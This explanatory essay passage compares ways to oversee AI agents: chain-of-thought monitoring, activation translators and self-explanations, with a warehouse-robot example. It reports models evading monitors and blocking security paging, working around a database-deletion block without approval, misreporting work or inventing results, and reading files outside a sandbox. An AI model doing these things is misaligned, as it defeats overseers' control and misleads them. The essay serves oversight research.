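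Agents may also become harder to read as they become more capable. The evidence concerns the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make this reasoning meaningfully less informative to a monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. They found that better base models and some changes of architecture improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what their written reasoning looks like. They therefore expect models to become harder to monitor. The two findings can both be true, because the later paper predicts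 what will happen at larger scales from indirect measures, which Pachocki and colleagues call imperfect.

### What developers say they do

The clearest public policies on keeping a signal out of training also concern the chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the accompanying guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought during this training. This recommendation doesn't establish that all of OpenAI's own runs already comply. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, so misconduct visible in a model's actions would still affect its reward.

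A policy like this can fail by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Overseers who thought the reasoning was independent of the reward were therefore partly mistaken. This doesn't prove that the models learned to write misleading reasoning, since that depends on whether the reward responded to the reasoning's content.

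OpenAI also monitors activations, using classifiers rather than text translators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check every token a model produces and refer possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the monitoring flagged a model that had reached the live internet during training. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

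In these accounts, the classifiers inform people, who can then stop a run. OpenAI also filters whole model versions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release. It also says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. As with the hundred policies, a version that passes could still have any flaw the review cannot detect.

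### Should developers train on the reports?

Rejecting 30 policies is easy in a simulator, but a company cannot discard 30 frontier models, so it has a reason to train on the reports instead. If a translator finds a dangerous habit that nothing else reveals, it may seem perverse to leave the habit in place just to keep the translator independent. The LatentQA results also show that training through a translator can change a model's behaviour in the intended direction.

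The case against rewarding an agent for clean reports is that a signal can reveal misconduct partly because training has not acted on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that chains of thought, like activations, may contain information that a model is rewarded for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. A reward for clean reports would also favor activations that don't reveal this information. If this went wrong, the agent would still misbehave, but the reports would no longer warn its developers.

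Some training signals may avoid this trade-off because they do not penalise unfavourable reports. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model gains nothing by making its conduct look acceptable. The extra stage improved monitoring in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. In models without this damage, it also helped monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses. However, a private code can also be informative, as the one-pixel explanations of handwritten digits showed, so developers would need to check the results with readers that took no part in the training.

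Whether to train the warehouse robot on the translator's reports depends largely on what other evidence the developers have. If a location log also shows the robot entering the pedestrian zone, they can penalise the entry and keep the reports out of the reward. The reports then remain useful for checking whether the training worked. Training on the reports is most tempting when only the translator can detect a flaw, but then the developers have no other way to check whether training removed the flaw or only the report of it.

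## What does each arrangement offer an overseer?

An auditor deciding whether to release the warehouse robot can spend weeks on one suspicious habit, while a supervisor watching the robot drive has seconds, so they need different things from a report. The table compares the self-explaining agent, the separate translator, and the copied explainer, which is a copy of the agent that developers train to explain the frozen original.

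| Job | What the overseer must be able to trust | Self-explaining agent | Separate translator | Copied explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing before release | A hidden flaw shows up in at least some reports | Anyone who can question the agent; cheap | Anyone with its latent states; training, then selective reading | Anyone with its weights; training, then cheap questions |
| Watching an agent as it runs | A warning comes in time, with few false alarms | Developer, or a customer who sees the text; cheap | Developer; too expensive for every state | Developer; a second network running alongside |
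| Investigating an incident | The report describes the version that acted, at the moment it acted | Anyone with the logs; cheap | Anyone with saved latent states and a matching translator | Anyone with the saved weights; also answers "what if" questions |
| Justifying a decision to someone affected | The stated reason made the difference | Anyone can ask; only someone who can run replays can check | Developer; shows what the state contained, not what mattered | Developer; predicts what would have changed the decision, then checks |

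### Auditing before release

An outside auditor can question a self-explaining agent through the same interface customers use. To train a translator, the auditor needs the agent's latent states. Training a copied explainer or a natural language autoencoder also requires the agent's weights, because both start as copies of the agent. Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but those autoencoders do not translate the latent states of Anthropic's own models.

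Even access to written reasoning is limited. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a near-final version of the language model GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Given how often Astra suspected a test and how short the testing period was, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

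One possible compromise for the warehouse robot is that the auditor chooses the simulated scenes and the developers return the latent states. At four bytes per number, a state of 1,536 numbers takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a million states would fit on a memory stick. That is enough to train a translator on questions with known answers, without the developers sharing the weights. The auditor would still have to trust that the states came from the version the developers plan to release, but could ask to watch them rerun a few scenes.

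Outside testing is worth some effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that the company's own assessments did not. In one, a partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. These incidents show that a second team looks in different places, but they don't show that a translator would have caught the same problems.

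### Watching an agent as it runs

If the robot updates its latent state ten times a second and a translator writes 300 tokens about each state, an overseer who reads everything must read 3,000 tokens a second for a single robot. Anthropic considers its autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training for much the same reason. Developers can continuously run probes that need little compute and use the translator only when a probe fires, but a probe detects only what its builders thought to look for.

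A language model's chain of thought takes no extra work to produce, and it can reveal intentions that the model's actions do not. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. OpenAI gives this as a reason to monitor the chain of thought as well as the actions.

With Astra, released in September 2026, the chain of thought became less useful for monitoring. OpenAI compared three monitors: one saw only the chain of thought, one saw only actions and outputs, and one saw everything. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its chain of thought, and generally harder from everything together, but easier from its actions and outputs alone. Most of the loss came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty, and the gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer. Astra was also much better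 at shaping its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such requests only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra reached 60.9%.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning. If so, keeping ratings out of the reward does not guarantee that an agent's own reports stay informative. The model can also write down less of its reasoning because it no longer needs to write as much.

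The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions, but it sometimes kept the production monitoring system from paging the security team. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

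OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought, and the system card names activation monitoring and confessions as candidates. Meanwhile, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in deployments to outside customers, at what the company calls "significant compute cost".

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra, because other companies might extend the technique until the reasoning steps are completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But if more reasoning moves out of the text, language models will resemble the warehouse robot, and their overseers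 will need translators for the same reason.

### Investigating an incident

Suppose the robot knocks over a shelf at 14:02 and nobody asks why until the next morning. An explanation head that reads the current state can't reliably report what happened. If the developers saved the latent states, they can run the head, or a translator built after the accident, on the state from 14:02. Saving ten states a second takes about 220 megabytes an hour. They should also keep the weights, since a translator fitted to a later version of the model may misread the old states.

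A copied explainer can suggest what would have prevented the accident, such as better lighting. Investigators can then rerun the scene with that change on the frozen original, which also shows whether the copy was describing itself rather than the original. They need the developers' cooperation for this and for almost everything else except the ordinary logs.

Anthropic's investigation of the unexpected Russian replies shows how a translation can start an inquiry without settling it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" to rule out the user's mention of vodka as the cause, and the model still answered in Russian. They also found early references to the new language in transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They then settled the question using the training data, which anyone with access could have checked without trusting the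 autoencoder.

### Justifying a decision to someone affected

Suppose the robot keeps serving one packing station last, and the worker there loses a bonus. She needs to know what caused this so that she can dispute it or change it. The robot might explain that it was keeping clear of other workers, but this may be untrue. A translator might report that the latent state contains the station's distance, the floor's condition and the worker's usual pace, but this doesn't establish which of these led the robot to serve her last.

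The copied explainer suits this job best because developers can train it to predict what would have changed the decision. The worker should still get the result of a replay, not just the copy's prediction. She cannot run a replay herself, so someone with access to the robot has to run it for her, preferably someone outside the team whose product is in dispute.

An agent's public explanation sometimes reveals more than its private reasoning. OpenAI tested Astra on health questions after adding a patient's opinion to them. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. That is good for patients, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the influence.

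### How developers combined reports in 2026

All the published practice concerns language models. In February, Anthropic used activation oracles in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, along with other interpretability tools such as attribution graphs. By the summer it had a pipeline, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that compares a translator's descriptions with what the model wrote. Behavioural monitoring flags worrying transcripts, and an investigator built on Claude reads them with an autoencoder, looking for places where the autoencoder's descriptions contradict the model's stated reasoning or go beyond it. Claude then groups the findings, and people review them.

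In one transcript, Claude Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules covered the same receipt. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice but did not note the overlap.

In another case, the model tried to delete rows from a production database, but a policy blocked it. The model wrote down two options, working around the block or handing the task back to the user, and chose the workaround. The descriptions suggested that it represented the user as having approved, but the transcript contains no approval.

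The September run on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed similar patterns, including cases where the model appeared to have chosen a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. If the descriptions are right, the written reasoning in those cases did not produce the decision. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

Both runs used activations from early snapshots, so they are weaker evidence about the released models. They also covered transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged. The pipeline can therefore explain suspicious behaviour, but it is unlikely to find a problem that didn't show in what the model wrote or did.

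OpenAI's published comparison relies more on reasoning and actions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor judged the chain of thought, which reveals less for Astra, so some of the drop may be due to missed misbehaviour. Missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the published examples involve visible actions, such as extracting a password-like token from a running service.

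### Two reports on the same problem

As an illustration, suppose that the robot's own reports miss 20% of problems and a translator's reports miss 30%. If the errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of problems. If the translator misses everything that the robot's own reports miss, both miss 20%, and the translator has added nothing. Write *a* and *b* for the two miss rates and *r* for the correlation between the misses. Then

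P(both miss) = *ab* + *r* √( *a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*) )

With a correlation of only 0.3, both miss about 11.5%, nearly twice the figure for independent errors.

Shared labels are one cause of correlated errors. If the developers train the explanation head and the translator on the same narrations, and glare hid the spill from the narrators, both systems learn to report a clear aisle. Separate labels can also lead to correlated errors if the raters share a bias. For example, raters who find talk of floor reflections odd will discourage it in both systems.

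Shared pretraining is harder to avoid. Two systems built on the same language model are likely to make the same guesses about warehouses, and a copied explainer starts with everything the agent has learned, including its mistakes. The copy's similarity to the agent gives it better access to the agent's states, but may also make it less useful as an independent check.

Anthropic's pipeline has this weakness because Claude is the model being studied, the starting point for the translator, and the investigator. Anthropic has measured one symptom, favouritism. Claude Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them. That bias is tiny, but the test doesn't detect whether two models overlook the same thing, which can happen without favouritism.

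Developers can estimate the overlap by planting problems. At the miss rates above, both reports would miss about 12 of 200 planted problems if their errors were independent, and 40 if their errors overlapped completely. If both missed 35, the second report would add very little. The true overlap could be worse, though, because problems that developers know how to plant may be easier to detect than real ones.

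The 6% figure assumes that the translator reads every trip. If it reads only the trips on which the robot's own report raised a concern, it misses the 20% of problems that the robot's reports missed. Adding a random tenth of the other trips would catch only 1.4 of those 20 percentage points. Sampling works much better for a flaw that recurs. If a flaw affects 50 trips that the robot's reports missed, the chance that the translator catches the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%, unless it tends to miss that particular flaw.

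More warnings also mean more false alarms. Suppose each source wrongly warns about 5% of sound trips, again independently. Developers who review a trip when either source warns will review almost 10% of sound trips. If they wait for both to warn, they will review only 0.25% of sound trips but miss 44% of problems. A supervisor can review a trip when either source warns and still require more evidence before stopping the robot for good.

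### When the reports disagree

When two reports conflict, the disagreement is most useful for deciding what to test. Averaging the reports, or trusting whichever source is usually more accurate, loses that information. The overseer should start with the easiest checks, confirming that both reports concern the same moment and the same version of the agent, and that the translator still makes its claim when given neighbouring states but not when given none.

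An overseer can often settle the rest by checking records. In one coding session, Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that one of its two game strategies had won decisively "in my runs". The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had never run anything and was inventing the result. The transcript alone was enough to confirm this, because the session had no tool for running code.

Where there is no record, the overseer needs an experiment for which the two reports predict different results, such as the replays of the robot's detour without the worker and with a dry floor. A motive, like the one in the expense audit, is harder to test. Researchers could change "lenient" to "strict" in the autoencoder's description and steer the model with the difference, as in the experiment on rewards for even numbers. If the model then noted the overlap, the description probably captured something that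 affected the report. Failure to note it would be less informative, because the method might not have worked.

The overseer can postpone any action that would be hard to undo until somebody has settled the matter. A robot can wait at the entrance to an aisle without much disruption, and a coding agent can leave the database rows where they are.

### Which report to rely on

The first argument for self-explanation is that people outside the developer can use it. Customers, regulators and small research groups will mostly have to work with what an agent writes, and they have to take the developer's word for the results of any method that only the developer can use. Before the release of Claude Opus 5, the UK's AI Security Institute used full access to the chain of thought to compare the reasoning of Anthropic's models with their outputs, without needing any activations. It found a discrepancy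 in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5 and 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5.

Self-reports also suit questions about intentions and plans. A natural language autoencoder reads one activation at a time, but a long plan may be spread over many. If a language model has to write its plan down to carry it out, the text is part of the plan. The warehouse robot doesn't have this advantage, because it plans in latent states without using its explanation head.

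A separately trained translator has the advantage that it isn't rewarded for the agent's success. When developers find an error, they can retrain the translator without changing the agent, whereas correcting a self-explaining agent's reports may change its driving. Other teams can also test the translator by training their own with different labels and language models, then comparing them on planted facts. Separation doesn't make a translator truthful, but it gives the overseer more ways to detect false reports.

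For the warehouse robot, a separate translator seems better for a release audit or an accident investigation, where there is time to check its reports. For routine supervision, the robot's own explanations and a few probes are probably enough, as long as a person or a translator also examines trips where nothing seemed wrong. The choice is less clear for a language model that writes out its reasoning. The model's chain of thought may still be the best single source on what it intends, but Astra's results suggest that developers should have a translator ready before they need to replace that source.
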